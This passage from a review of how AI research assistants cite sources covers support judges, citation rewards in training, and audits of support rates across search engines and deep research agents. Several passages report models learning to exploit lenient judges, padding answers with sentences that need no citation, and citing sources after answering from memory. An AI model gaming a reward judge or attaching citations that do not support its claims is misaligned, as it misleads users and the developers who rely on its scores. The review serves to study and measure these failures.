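With 25 labelled citations and a target of 90 per cent, *k* is 23.4, rounded up to 24. The program then flags every new citation that scores no higher than the 24th-lowest labelled score. If new unsupported citations resemble the labelled ones, this catches at least 90 per cent of them on average. In a test with 25 labelled citations, it caught 92 per cent, while a cut-off at the ordinary 90th percentile caught 85 per cent.

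That condition is hard to meet. The unsupported examples in the main test were easy ones, made by pairing a claim with the wrong passage from the same paper. The cut-off that caught 90 per cent of them caught only 37 per cent of the unsupported claims in SciFact, where the passages were more closely related to the claims. With labelled examples of the harder kind, the developer can restore the guarantee, but people then have to review more flagged citations.

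Their software also tries to repair a flagged citation by moving it to another retrieved passage. A simple program that ranks passages by the words they share with the claim put the right one first 69 per cent of the time. A passage that contradicts the claim can share just as many words with it, so the judge checks the new passage before the citation is moved. In real answers, though, most flagged claims could not be repaired this way because no retrieved passage supported them.

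Revising the claim itself is another option. RARR, a method from 2023, writes questions about a finished answer, searches the web for evidence and edits statements that conflict with what it finds. These edits can improve support but also change what the answer meant, so RARR's evaluation also measured how much of the original text was kept.

Xu and colleagues used CiteEval-Auto to revise only the citations. It proposed additions and deletions, a program applied them, and the cycle repeated. Ratings rose for every model they tried, and larger models reached their peak sooner. But CiteEval-Auto both proposed the changes and rated the results, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement a human reader would notice.

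### Rewarding citations in training

GopherCite's reward model learned from human ratings, but more recent training methods often use a prompted judge's scores directly as the reward. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to deep research, the judge compares each claim with all the text cited for it and gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. A claim without a citation gets 1 if the judge classifies it as not needing one, and 0 otherwise. The reward combines these scores with a precision score and a check that the citations point to text the system has stored.

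*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives the weights for a similar reward:

Citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × format score

Perfectly formatted citations that support nothing would still earn 0.4 out of 1. The judge's instructions are also lenient. A statement counts as fully supported if the cited text supports "most information" in it, whereas Rashkin and colleagues' standard gives no credit to a statement that is only mostly supported. Training on this reward may therefore do little to correct one wrong date in an otherwise accurate sentence.

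According to Leung and colleagues, a model in training can learn to produce more bad citations if the judge accepts them, and may learn to hedge or cite less if the judge rejects good ones. Two judges with the same F1 can have different effects on a model, so a developer needs to know both error rates before choosing a judge.

Training can improve both citations and answers, but it doesn't always. *C²-Cite* (2026) reports that its fine-tuned model beat Front, an earlier model trained to cite, by an average of 5.8 per cent on citation quality and 17.4 per cent on correctness across three datasets. Front had high citation scores, but its answers to ELI5 questions were worse than those of a competing method.

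Some methods don't use a support judge. SelfCite, from 2025, removes the cited sentences from the model's input and measures how much less probable the model's own answer becomes. It also keeps only those sentences and measures whether the answer stays probable. A citation earns a reward if the answer depends on it, which is closer to testing whether the source shaped the answer than whether it supports the answer.

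*ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small model to find a citation that has been hidden in a published scientific paper. The model searches for the missing source and gets a reward only if it picks the one that the author cited. This reward doesn't depend on a judge that the model could learn to exploit. But several papers may support the same sentence, and the model gets no reward for finding one that the author didn't cite.

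### Whether higher scores mean better citations

GopherCite provides the clearest evidence that people can notice such gains. Raters approved about ten percentage points more of its single-attempt answers after reinforcement learning, on both sets of questions. But the raters applied the same standard the reward model had learned, and other readers might apply a different one.

A model that outperforms others under one automatic judge can do worse than them under another. The two LongCite models, fine-tuned to answer with citations, outperformed commercial models under an earlier scoring method that used GPT-4o as the judge. On CiteEval-Auto, they scored 0.56, while GPT-4o scored 0.90. Xu and colleagues suggest that the earlier method overrated long answers because it gave full marks to every sentence that needed no citation. LongCite's answers averaged about nine sentences and GPT-4o's about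 two. DR Tulu's reward also gives full marks to sentences that need no citation, so a model could raise its score by adding more of them.

Leung and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues, in which training with weak judges raised the scores those judges gave but not the scores from a panel of stronger judges. They contrast this with earlier work showing that a strong model can learn well from a weaker supervisor. An imperfect judge can therefore be useful in training, but the scores it gives are poor evidence that the training worked.

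The correction formula can't solve this problem, because training changes the judge's error rates. A model trained against the judge learns to produce answers that the judge accepts, including ones it accepts by mistake. If the trained model scored 96 per cent with the judge from the earlier example, the old error rates would give an impossible true share of 110 per cent. People have to label a fresh sample of the trained model's answers.

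### How much text a citation should cover

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, found that models cite short passages less well than long ones, although short passages are supposed to be easier for readers to check. They tested four open-weight models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, on 585 questions about long documents. They divided each document, without changing its text, into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences, and the models cited the blocks by number.

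The comparison covered only claims that cited similar numbers of sentences in total, to avoid rewarding models just for citing more text. Citation F1 was highest with blocks of 4 to 8 sentences in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and with larger blocks in the other four. The best block size raised the score by 2 to 97 per cent over the smallest available size, with a median of 40 per cent, while the correctness of the answers hardly changed.

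A language model judged the citations. On 200 claims, its citation F1 matched the researchers' labels 81 per cent of the time. Agreement was similar for small, medium and large blocks, so the judge doesn't seem to favour any size.

However, the scoring rule may favour larger blocks, because it counts a block as relevant if any part of it is relevant. Suppose a model cites eight separate sentences and four of them are relevant, for a precision of 50 per cent. If the same eight sentences formed two blocks, each with two relevant sentences, precision would be 100 per cent. Wang and colleagues reply that recall, which doesn't have this problem, falls when the blocks get very large. That shows that larger blocks don't always score better, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement from single sentences to paragraphs is due to the scoring rule.

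The comparison by total length has another problem. A claim can reach a total of eight sentences with one citation to an eight-sentence block, but it needs eight separate citations to single sentences, and claims that need so many may be harder to support. A second experiment avoids this by including claims of every length. Wang and colleagues used half of the questions to choose the best block size for each type of task, then tested it on the other half. F1 was 16 to 30 per cent higher than with single sentences, though the lenient rule for precision still applied.

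Neither experiment measured how long people take to check a citation. While labelling their sample, the researchers had the impression that they often had to read beyond a cited block of one or two sentences to judge the claim. With blocks of 16 or more sentences, most of the work was finding the relevant part.

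## How often the cited passages support the claims

Researchers who have audited real systems report support rates from 7 to almost 90 per cent. The systems differ a great deal, and so do the audits, because each team chose its own questions, judge and counting rules. The same paragraph can score 100 per cent under one set of rules and 40 per cent under another.

### Four search engines in 2023

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues collected responses from four search engines that wrote answers with citations: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. Each engine got the same 1,450 queries from 12 sources. Some were old Google searches, and others were essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. For one set, the researchers watched for new posts on the ELI5 forum and submitted each one immediately, so that an engine could not find the forum's replies.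 Thirty-four crowd workers judged the answers, with one worker per answer.

| Engine | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) | Helpfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| perplexity.ai | 68.7 | 72.7 | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 | 4.48 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 | 4.34 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 | 4.62 |

On average, the cited pages fully supported 51.5 per cent of the sentences, and 74.5 per cent of the citations supported their sentence. YouChat often gave no citations, which considerably lowered the average share of fully supported sentences; the other three engines averaged 65 per cent. NeevaAI declined to answer 23 per cent of the queries, while the others answered nearly all of them, but Liu and colleagues found no sign that skipping queries had improved NeevaAI's scores.

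The engines with the most precise citations seemed the least helpful. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between the two, but calculating it from the four rows of the table gives the same figure, so it appears to rest on four data points. The helpfulness scores also differ by less than 0.3. They attribute the pattern to copying. Bing Chat's sentences were closer in wording to the cited pages than any other engine's, and a page nearly always supports a sentence copied from it. When the researchers asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but most of the answer was about the wrong subject.

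### Search engines and research agents in August 2025

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested newer systems for DeepTRACE, with results as of 27 August 2025. Of their 303 questions, 168 were debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of contested issues, and 135 came from specialists in fields such as meteorology and medicine. The researchers tested nine systems, counting OpenAI's web search as one system although they tested it with two models. They used scripts to copy the answers from the systems' public websites, so the results describe what ordinary users would have seen.

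The table covers the deep research modes and GPT-5's ordinary web search. DeepTRACE computes the accuracy and thoroughness scores from its grids of claims and sources. The last column gives the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supports.

| System | Statements per answer | Accuracy (%) | Thoroughness (%) | Unsupported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 142 | 79.1 | 87.5 | 12.5 |
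| You.com deep research | 53 | 72.3 | 83.5 | 74.6 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 37 | 62.1 | 13.2 | 90.2 |
| Perplexity deep research | 30 | 58.0 | 9.1 | 97.5 |
| Gemini deep research | 24 | 50.3 | 27.1 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5 with web search | 35 | 31.4 | 17.9 | 58.9 |

For the older search modes, accuracy ranged from 40 to 68 per cent, and 23 to 47 per cent of relevant statements were unsupported. Deep research did not reliably improve on ordinary search. OpenAI's agent did much better than its search mode, but most of the other agents had a larger share of unsupported statements than any of the older search modes.

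GPT-5 was also the default judge, so the top-ranked agent was graded by a model from its own family. Bias towards that family can't fully explain the agent's rank, because GPT-5's search mode had the lowest accuracy in the table under the same judge.

Several of the numbers are odd. The table gives Gemini's accuracy as 50.3 per cent, but the text gives 40.3, and the abstract's range of 40 to 80 per cent fits the lower figure. For GPT-5 deep research, the shares of relevant statements, supported statements, necessary sources and possible correct citations are all exactly 87.5 per cent, which would be a strange coincidence for four averages over 303 questions.

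Perplexity's figures are hard to reconcile. An average report had about 30 statements, 7 of them relevant to the question, and 6 citations, of which three or four were accurate (58 per cent). But if 97.5 per cent of relevant statements had no support, fewer than one report in five contained a supported relevant statement. Both percentages can be right only if most of the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge classed as irrelevant, or if a few reports contained most of the citations. The finding that these agents left many statements unsupported may well be right, but the exact percentages are not safe to quote on their own.

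### Fourteen models in one research agent

In May 2026, Onweller and colleagues at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers published the broadest comparison of models. They took their queries from BrowseComp, a set of questions for browsing agents, and from *DeepResearch Bench* (Du et al., 2026), which Rao and colleagues had used for their first test of links.

Every model ran in the same research agent, with instructions on citation format and the minimum amount of searching. The results therefore apply to the models in this agent, and the companies' own deep research products may do better or worse. The first column of the table is the share of queries for which the model produced a report with valid citations.

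| Model | Cited report (%) | Link opens (%) | Page on topic (%) | Page supports claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Codex | 100.0 | 96.9 | 91.9 | 54.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7 | 98.9 | 88.3 | 51.8 |
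| Pixtral Large | 16.7 | 100.0 | 64.9 | 51.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0 | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0 | 94.7 | 82.9 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0 | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0 | 80.8 | 60.6 | 34.3 |
| OSS-120B | 40.0 | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 per cent of links opened and at least 80 per cent of pages were on topic, but only 39 to 77 per cent supported the claim. A reader who checks only that a link opens and that the page is on topic will miss most of the failures.

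Some newer models did worse than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2. Haiku, Anthropic's small model, came second overall. All these companies have since released newer models, and these results give no reason to assume that those models cite better.

The study may also be smaller than the 130 queries Onweller and colleagues report. Every figure in the first column is a multiple of one thirtieth, and several are impossible with 130 queries. For instance, 25 successes out of 30 gives 83.3 per cent, but no whole number out of 130 does. If each model answered 30 queries, the score for Pixtral Large is based on five reports. The other scores are based on more reports, but differences of a few points in the middle of the table probably mean little.

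Onweller and colleagues see a trade-off between citing more and being right. GPT-5 Mini produced the most cited statements, 1,272, and had the lowest support of the eleven models. They suggest that a model combining more passages is more likely to attribute facts to the wrong page. However, comparing models from different companies is weak evidence for this, because the models differ in many other ways. Rao and colleagues' second test checked only whether links worked. GPT-5.1 gave 46 links per question and had twice the share of dead links that Gemini 2.5 Pro had with 11. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 28 links per question, had a larger share of dead links than either.

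### More searching and less support

To test the idea more directly, Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could make. A tool call is a single action, such as running a search or opening a page. The table shows the percentage of citations that supported their claims.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
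| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

At every setting, more than 92 per cent of the links worked and more than 92 per cent of the pages were on topic. Only the score for whether the pages supported the claims fell. Onweller and colleagues report an average drop of 42 per cent, but this is 42 percentage points, the average of a 62-point drop for GPT-5.4 and a 22-point drop for Opus 4.6. As a share of the original score, the drop was 79 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 28 per cent for Opus 4.6.

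A decline of this size would be bad news for deep research, since long searches are its selling point. But the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Onweller and colleagues don't give the number of citations behind each figure, though the percentages imply a minimum. For Opus 4.6, the first figure could come from as few as 5 citations and the last from as few as 19. If the samples were that small, chance could easily produce a fall from 80 to 58 per cent.

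The corresponding minimums for GPT-5.4 are 14 and 120. If the citations were independent, chance would be very unlikely to produce such a large fall, even with samples that small. But they are not independent, because a model that misreads one page may cite it ten times. The number of reports behind each row therefore matters more than the number of citations, and it is also missing.

The results also fit poorly with the main test, where the leading models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, apparently per query. Yet GPT-5.4 scored 48 per cent there, about the same as in this experiment with a limit of 10 calls.

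If the decline is real, it could come from information overload, the explanation Onweller and colleagues prefer, or from their scoring rule. The rule compares each claim with each cited page separately, so a sentence that combines facts from two pages and cites both fails twice. A model that has read fifty pages can write many more such sentences than one that has read two, and these would lower its score even if it never misread a page. To separate the two explanations, someone could judge the cited pages together, as Liu and colleagues' raters did, and check whether support still declines.

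### Which agent makes the mistakes

A deep research system often consists of several agents working in sequence, and an error can enter at any stage. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through AI-Q from Nvidia, MS-Agent from ModelScope, and TrajectoryKit, the three top-ranked open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench in May 2026. Outsiders can't use this method on commercial products, because it requires a log of everything each agent received and wrote.

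All three systems divide the work roughly the same way. A searcher condenses the pages a web search returns, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator directs the others and assembles the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter, which drafts one chapter at a time.

Hirsch and colleagues compare each sentence an agent writes with what that agent was given, on the assumption that its input is correct. Suppose the researcher passes on two notes about standing desks. One reports the Dutch trial and cites it, and the other gives a typical price with no citation. The orchestrator can then go wrong in four ways:

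- It hallucinates, for example by writing that the workers took less sick leave, which is in neither note.
- It relies on uncited input by repeating the price.
- It repeats the trial's result but drops the citation.
- It combines the trial with another cited study but keeps only one of the two citations.

For 20 questions from DeepResearch Bench, GPT-5 mini judged a sample of up to ten sentences per agent. The table shows the percentage of sentences with one of these errors. For the copied excerpts, GPT-5 mini instead checked whether each had lost context it needed.

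| Task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying excerpts from a page | 3.8 | 6.4 | – |
| Summarizing one page | – | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Summarizing all the pages from a search | 62.0 | – | – |
| Writing research notes | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Drafting chapters | – | 61.6 | – |
| Assembling the report | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

Agents that handled one page at a time did well, but those that had to merge several pages had much higher error rates, which is consistent with Onweller and colleagues' idea about overload. The agents also ran on different models. MS-Agent's searcher used the small GPT-5 nano and made almost no mistakes on single pages, while its reporter used the larger GPT-5 mini and erred in most of its sentences. Task difficulty seems to have mattered more than model size here.

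The finished reports had a citation recall of 58.7 per cent for AI-Q, 28.5 per cent for MS-Agent and 7.1 per cent for TrajectoryKit. Hirsch and colleagues traced each error backwards from the sentence in the report. If the orchestrator had made an error of its own, they attributed the error to the orchestrator. If not, they checked the agent that had supplied the material, and so on until they found an error or reached the original page.

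By this method, the orchestrator caused 84.7 per cent of the errors in AI-Q's reports, 52.6 per cent in MS-Agent's and all of them in TrajectoryKit's. The figure for AI-Q is surprising, because its researcher got 71 per cent of its sentences wrong and its orchestrator only 31 per cent. This is partly because many of the researcher's notes never reach the report. The method also favours this result, because it searches backwards from the end and stops at the first error. If the researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the method counts only the orchestrator's error.

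The systems differed more in the kind of error they made than in where it occurred. In AI-Q, about 70 per cent of the orchestrator's errors were in citing facts that were in its input. In MS-Agent the share was 99 per cent, partly because the report sometimes cited the reporter's internal notes, which a reader can't open, instead of web pages. Errors like these can be repaired, since a source for the claim often exists in the system. In TrajectoryKit, 95 per cent of the errors were hallucinations. Typically, the orchestrator made up a precise statistic and attached it to a real source that didn't contain it.

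TrajectoryKit uses a small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, for every agent. Hirsch and colleagues think a model's ability largely determines whether a system invents facts or misplaces citations. They acknowledge that this is only an observation, and that a proper test would require running the same system with the same model in every role. Their judge is also imperfect, choosing the same label as people for 76 per cent of 50 sentences, all from AI-Q.

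DeepResearch Bench scores a report's quality separately from its citations. For the citations, Du et al. measure accuracy and the number of effective citations. TrajectoryKit's quality score was competitive with MS-Agent's, so a developer who looked only at that score would not have noticed that the cited sources supported only one in fourteen of TrajectoryKit's claims.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two simple fixes on AI-Q, using all 50 English questions in the collection. In one, they gave the orchestrator the original excerpts instead of the researcher's notes. In the other, they added a sentence to its instructions telling it not to use information without a citation.

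| Version of AI-Q | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 | 87.6 |
| With original excerpts | 69.7 | 94.1 |
| With the extra instruction | 69.6 | 91.0 |

Neither change noticeably reduced the quality score. The standard errors of the recall figures range from 3.2 to 4.1 points, so a gain of five points could be due to chance. However, both changes require few resources, and their effects were in the same direction. The unmodified system's recall was 58.7 per cent on the first 20 questions and 64.5 per cent on these 50, a larger difference than either change made.

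### Why the rates differ

Liu and colleagues found that 74.5 per cent of citations supported their sentence in 2023, and Onweller and colleagues found 48 per cent for GPT-5.4 in 2026. The two studies differed in almost every other way, so we can't conclude from these figures that citations got worse.

DeepTRACE's questions were harder than those in Liu and colleagues' earlier audit. More than half were debate questions, a type on which Liu and colleagues had found low precision. The type of question made a large difference within their audit. Recall averaged 63 per cent on Google searches with a short factual answer and 44 per cent on the All Souls essay questions. Precision was also lowest on the essay questions, at 68 per cent. If no page answers the question directly, the engine has to fill the gaps itself. The share of dead links also varies by subject. In Rao and colleagues' test, 17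 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on medical questions were dead, compared with 4 per cent in mathematics.

Some audits use questions that few people would ask. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, mentions a test that gave five chatbots prompts designed to provoke errors, and cautions against applying the test's results to routine use.

Researchers also disagree about which sentences a citation covers. Liu and colleagues apply it only to the sentence that contains it. Onweller and colleagues' software also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Suppose a paragraph of five sentences has one link at the end, and the linked page supports only the last two sentences. Liu and colleagues would report 100 per cent precision, because the only citation supports its sentence, and 20 per cent recall, because only one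 of the five sentences has a supporting citation. Onweller and colleagues would compare all five sentences with the page and report that 40 per cent are supported.

Either reading can be correct, since a model may have had a source for the whole paragraph or only for the end of it. The choice between them matters more when paragraphs are longer.

A judge may also be unable to decide whether a page supports a claim. Onweller and colleagues count a citation as a failure if the page contradicts the claim, if the page omits it, or if the judge is uncertain. Suppose a judge accepts 50 of 100 citations, rejects 20 and is unsure about 30. The score is 50 per cent if the uncertain cases count as failures, but 71 per cent if they are left out. Counting them as failures is reasonable when measuring whether a reader can rely on a citation, but less reasonable when the result is described as the model's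 factual accuracy, because many of the uncertain claims may be true. Onweller and colleagues don't report how many of their failures were uncertain cases.

Pages that won't open cause a similar problem. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues left out the roughly 15 per cent of pages they could not read. If a claim's only good source was behind a paywall, the claim would presumably count as unsupported, even though the citation would not count as wrong. Hirsch and colleagues avoided the problem by using the text the system had stored when it read the page. Onweller and colleagues fetched the pages again and counted a paywall or robot check as a broken link. For the leading models, broken links can't explain much of the low support, because at most 6 per cent of their links failed.

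Some judges receive only part of a page. For the check on topic, Onweller and colleagues gave the judge the first 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. That is usually enough to identify an article's subject, but some extracted pages begin with menus and advertisements. Truncation would do far more harm in a check of support, since the evidence for a claim can be anywhere in a long document. Onweller and colleagues describe no such limit for that check, so truncation probably isn't the reason for the low scores.

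Scores also depend on how much text counts as evidence. In the test on medical guidelines described earlier, another model judged that the attached quotations fully supported 37 per cent of Claude Opus 5's claims. That is lower than most of the scores in the audits above, even though Opus 5 is newer than any model in them. But its judge had to find support for the whole claim in a short quotation, while the judges in those audits could search a page.

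Finally, the audits differ in what they leave out. Precision ignores sentences without citations, so an engine like YouChat can have a recall of 11 per cent and a precision of 64 per cent. Onweller and colleagues score only the reports that a model managed to produce, which raises the score of a model that fails on the hardest queries. Hirsch and colleagues skip tables, although research reports often put their numbers there.

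### From single claims to whole answers

All the rates so far are shares of claims or citations. A researcher can also count the answers in which every claim has support, and this figure is usually much lower. If each claim has support with probability *s*, independently of the others, the probability that all *n* claims in an answer have support is:

P(all supported) = *sⁿ*

If each claim has a 95 per cent chance of being supported, an answer of 20 claims has a 36 per cent chance of being fully supported. The last column of the table uses 142 claims, the average for a GPT-5 deep research report in DeepTRACE.

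| Support per claim | 5 claims | 20 claims | 142 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.07% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 24% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 49% |

No system in these audits comes close to 95 per cent, so a long report without a single unsupported claim should be very rare. A system whose statements are mostly supported can still give answers that are not fully supported, which is why audits of medical answers can sound more alarming than the others. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that SourceCheckup's developers tested whether cited sources supported the statements in models' medical answers. They found that working links did not guarantee a fully supported answer, even when the model had retrieved pages before writing.

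The formula assumes that errors are spread at random, and they probably aren't. If 95 per cent of claims are supported and every answer has 20 claims, the share of fully supported answers can be anywhere from zero to 95 per cent. It is zero if each answer contains exactly one unsupported claim, and 95 per cent if all the unsupported claims are in one answer out of twenty.

In the first case, a user needs to check every answer, but each contains only one mistake. In the second, most answers are fine, and checking two or three claims would be enough to expose a bad one. If researchers publish both rates, readers can see which case is closer to the results.

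## Supported claims that are false, and citations added after the fact

Even if every claim in these audits had support, some would still be false. When Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions, its answers were supported much more often than they were true.

### GopherCite and WebGPT on TruthfulQA

Raters judged the same GopherCite answers in two tasks. In the first, they saw each answer with its quotation and decided whether it was plausible and supported. In the second, they saw the answer without the quotation, next to correct and incorrect answers from the test, and decided whether it was literally true and whether it was informative. The table compares the results, in per cent, with those of the original Gopher, which gives no quotations.

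| Model | Supported and plausible | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | – | 31.0 | 82.2 | 21.2 |
| GopherCite, best of 16 | 59.3 | 22.4 | 96.9 | 22.2 |

Even if all the true answers were also supported and plausible, at least 37 per cent of GopherCite's answers were supported, plausible and false.

The fall from 31.0 to 22.4 per cent reflects how TruthfulQA scores replies such as "I have no comment", which it counts as true but uninformative. About 10 per cent of Gopher's answers were of this kind, compared with 0.2 per cent of GopherCite's, because GopherCite's developers had trained it to always answer. The two models gave true and informative answers about equally often, so the fall isn't evidence that quoting sources led the model into more misconceptions, but the quotations brought no clear gain in truth either.

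GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted a page that mentions the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a plot summary of *Fahrenheit 451*, a novel about a fireman who burns books. Raters marked both answers as supported, although their comments suggest they knew the claims weren't true.

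Both answers would fail a stricter standard of support. "According to the page, Red Bull gives you wings" is a poor account of a page that only reports a slogan, and the page's author would presumably object to it. Lenient judging therefore explains some of the gap between support and truth. But if a health website sincerely makes a false claim, an answer that accurately repeats it will meet any standard of support.

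Menick and colleagues also point out that the true answer to the Red Bull question is that the drink doesn't make wings grow, but if no page contains that denial, GopherCite has nothing to quote. It did better when asked how much of their brain people use, answering "all of it" and quoting an article that debunks the myth of the unused 90 per cent. A system that must quote therefore depends on someone having refuted the misconception. In training, a false answer with a quotation that almost fits can be preferred to a true answer without one. Menick and colleagues suggest also letting the model argue from common sense.

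WebGPT's best model gave true answers 75 per cent of the time, and true and informative ones 54 per cent of the time, more than any version of GPT-3 in the same test. Nakano and colleagues think this is because Bing filters its results and because they instructed contractors to prefer reliable sources. This is plausible, but they did not test it by removing the filter or the instructions. WebGPT also sometimes quoted very unreliable pages. Asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

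The 75 and 22 per cent figures don't show which system is more truthful. Nakano and colleagues cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens and removed any unfinished sentence at the end, which left about 3 per cent of the answers empty, and they counted these as true. About 21 per cent of the best model's answers were true but uninformative, while GopherCite's results include hardly any answers of this kind. The two teams also used different raters and procedures.

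### How reliable today's cited sources are

If reliable sources explain WebGPT's result, it matters which sites current assistants cite. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested four assistants on 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. The researchers reworded the claims to make the fact-checkers' own articles harder to find. They put each claim to the assistants in six ways, three as a user who wanted to check it and three as a user who believed it. They held all 600 conversations per assistant through the public websites.

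The researchers rated the credibility of sources using Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates about 8,000 websites. They counted government sites and research publications as credible and social media as mixed, and left unrated sites out of the credibility scores. They then used a language model to assess how many of each answer's claims the cited sources supported.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
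|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources per conversation | 14 | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| Credible sources (%) | 75.2 | 71.4 | 86.3 | 80.0 |
| Non-credible sources (%) | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Conversations citing a disinformation site (%) | 14 | 15 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Claims with support (%) | 82.8 | 84.5 | 86.0 | 74.1 |
| Claims with support from credible sources (%) | 77.3 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 71.6 |

The two OpenAI models cited so many sources that about one conversation in seven included a disinformation site, even though only about one source in fifty was non-credible. On the war in Ukraine, the four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets such as *News Pravda*. Qwen Chat seldom cited a non-credible source, but in the answers where it did, such sources supported about 60 per cent of the factual claims.

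The user's stated belief made little difference. GPT-4o's share of non-credible sources rose from 1.8 per cent for users who wanted to check a claim to 2.7 per cent for users who believed it, and the confidence intervals overlap. GPT-5 cited more credible sources in the 58 conversations where it used its "thinking" mode (86 per cent, compared with 70 per cent in the rest). But GPT-5 selected the mode automatically, so the questions in the two groups may have differed.

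The support figures are higher than in most of the audits in the previous section, partly because the test was more lenient. If a stretch of text had no citation, Vykopal and colleagues matched it with every source in the conversation. The last two rows are also hard to compare. On health, 77 per cent of Qwen Chat's claims had support but 81 per cent had support from credible sources, which would be impossible if the second group were part of the first. The judge examined each class of sources separately, and its verdicts were evidently not always consistent.

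These assistants have newer versions now, and the test was easy in one respect, because someone had already refuted every claim, including the myth about the brain. Fact-checking sites accounted for 16 to 35 per cent of the citations, but an assistant checking a new rumour would have no such articles to cite. Neither the credibility scores nor the support scores measure whether the assistant reached the right verdict on the claim.

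### Why an approved list of sources is not enough

A developer could keep *News Pravda* out of answers by letting the system cite only approved sites, and users of OpenAI's research agent can already restrict its searches this way. That would deal with the crudest failures. But Menick and colleagues point out that even a good source such as Wikipedia contains errors and biases, and that no list could cover every claim people ask about.

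Credible sources supported only 53 to 67 per cent of the claims in answers about local issues, the lowest share of any topic for all four assistants. An assistant restricted to a strict list of sources would have to leave many of these claims uncited or decline to answer.

Using a list also means approving whole websites, although one site can publish both careful and careless articles. Someone has to decide which sites belong on it, and Vykopal and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings they used may reflect regional or cultural biases. A list would not have prevented the answer about Red Bull either, since nothing was wrong with the page. Menick and colleagues propose helping people judge sources case by case, for example through debate, in which a second model looks for evidence against the answer.

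### Claims that no short quotation can support

Some true claims, such as the earlier example that no US president was ever an AI researcher, can't be supported by a quotation, however good the sources are. Debate offers a way to check such claims. An opponent searches for a president who was an AI researcher, and the claim stands if the search fails. This works well for presidents because there are few of them. For a claim such as "no trial has found that standing desks cause harm", a failed search is weaker evidence, since the opponent may have missed a trial.

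Claims about proportions are harder to verify. Menick and colleagues give the example that fewer than 30 per cent of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam". An opponent can't refute this by finding one article with the word, because the claim allows for many. The evidence has to be a count. If a program drew 100 of the articles at random and found the word in 10, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 6 to 17 per cent, which is good evidence for the claim. A reader could check the 100 articles but would have to trust that the program had chosen them at random.

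Other claims are conclusions from several facts. Citations can cover the facts, but the reader also needs the argument that connects them. Suppose an answer cites one page for a medicine's dose per kilogram and another for a child's average weight, and concludes that 200 mg is safe. Both citations may be accurate, but the multiplication may be wrong, or the medicine may be unsafe for children at any dose. A check that requires one of the pages to state the conclusion will reject it even if it is right.

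Rewarding a system only for claims that a passage supports discourages it from making these kinds of claim, including the ones a user needs. The system could show its count or reasoning instead, but someone would have to check those too.

### Testing whether the model used the source

These cases all concern whether the source is good evidence, which is separate from whether the model used it. Wallat and colleagues call it "post-rationalisation" when a model answers from memory and then finds a document that seems to agree. They tested for it in Cohere's Command R+, a model built to answer from retrieved documents.

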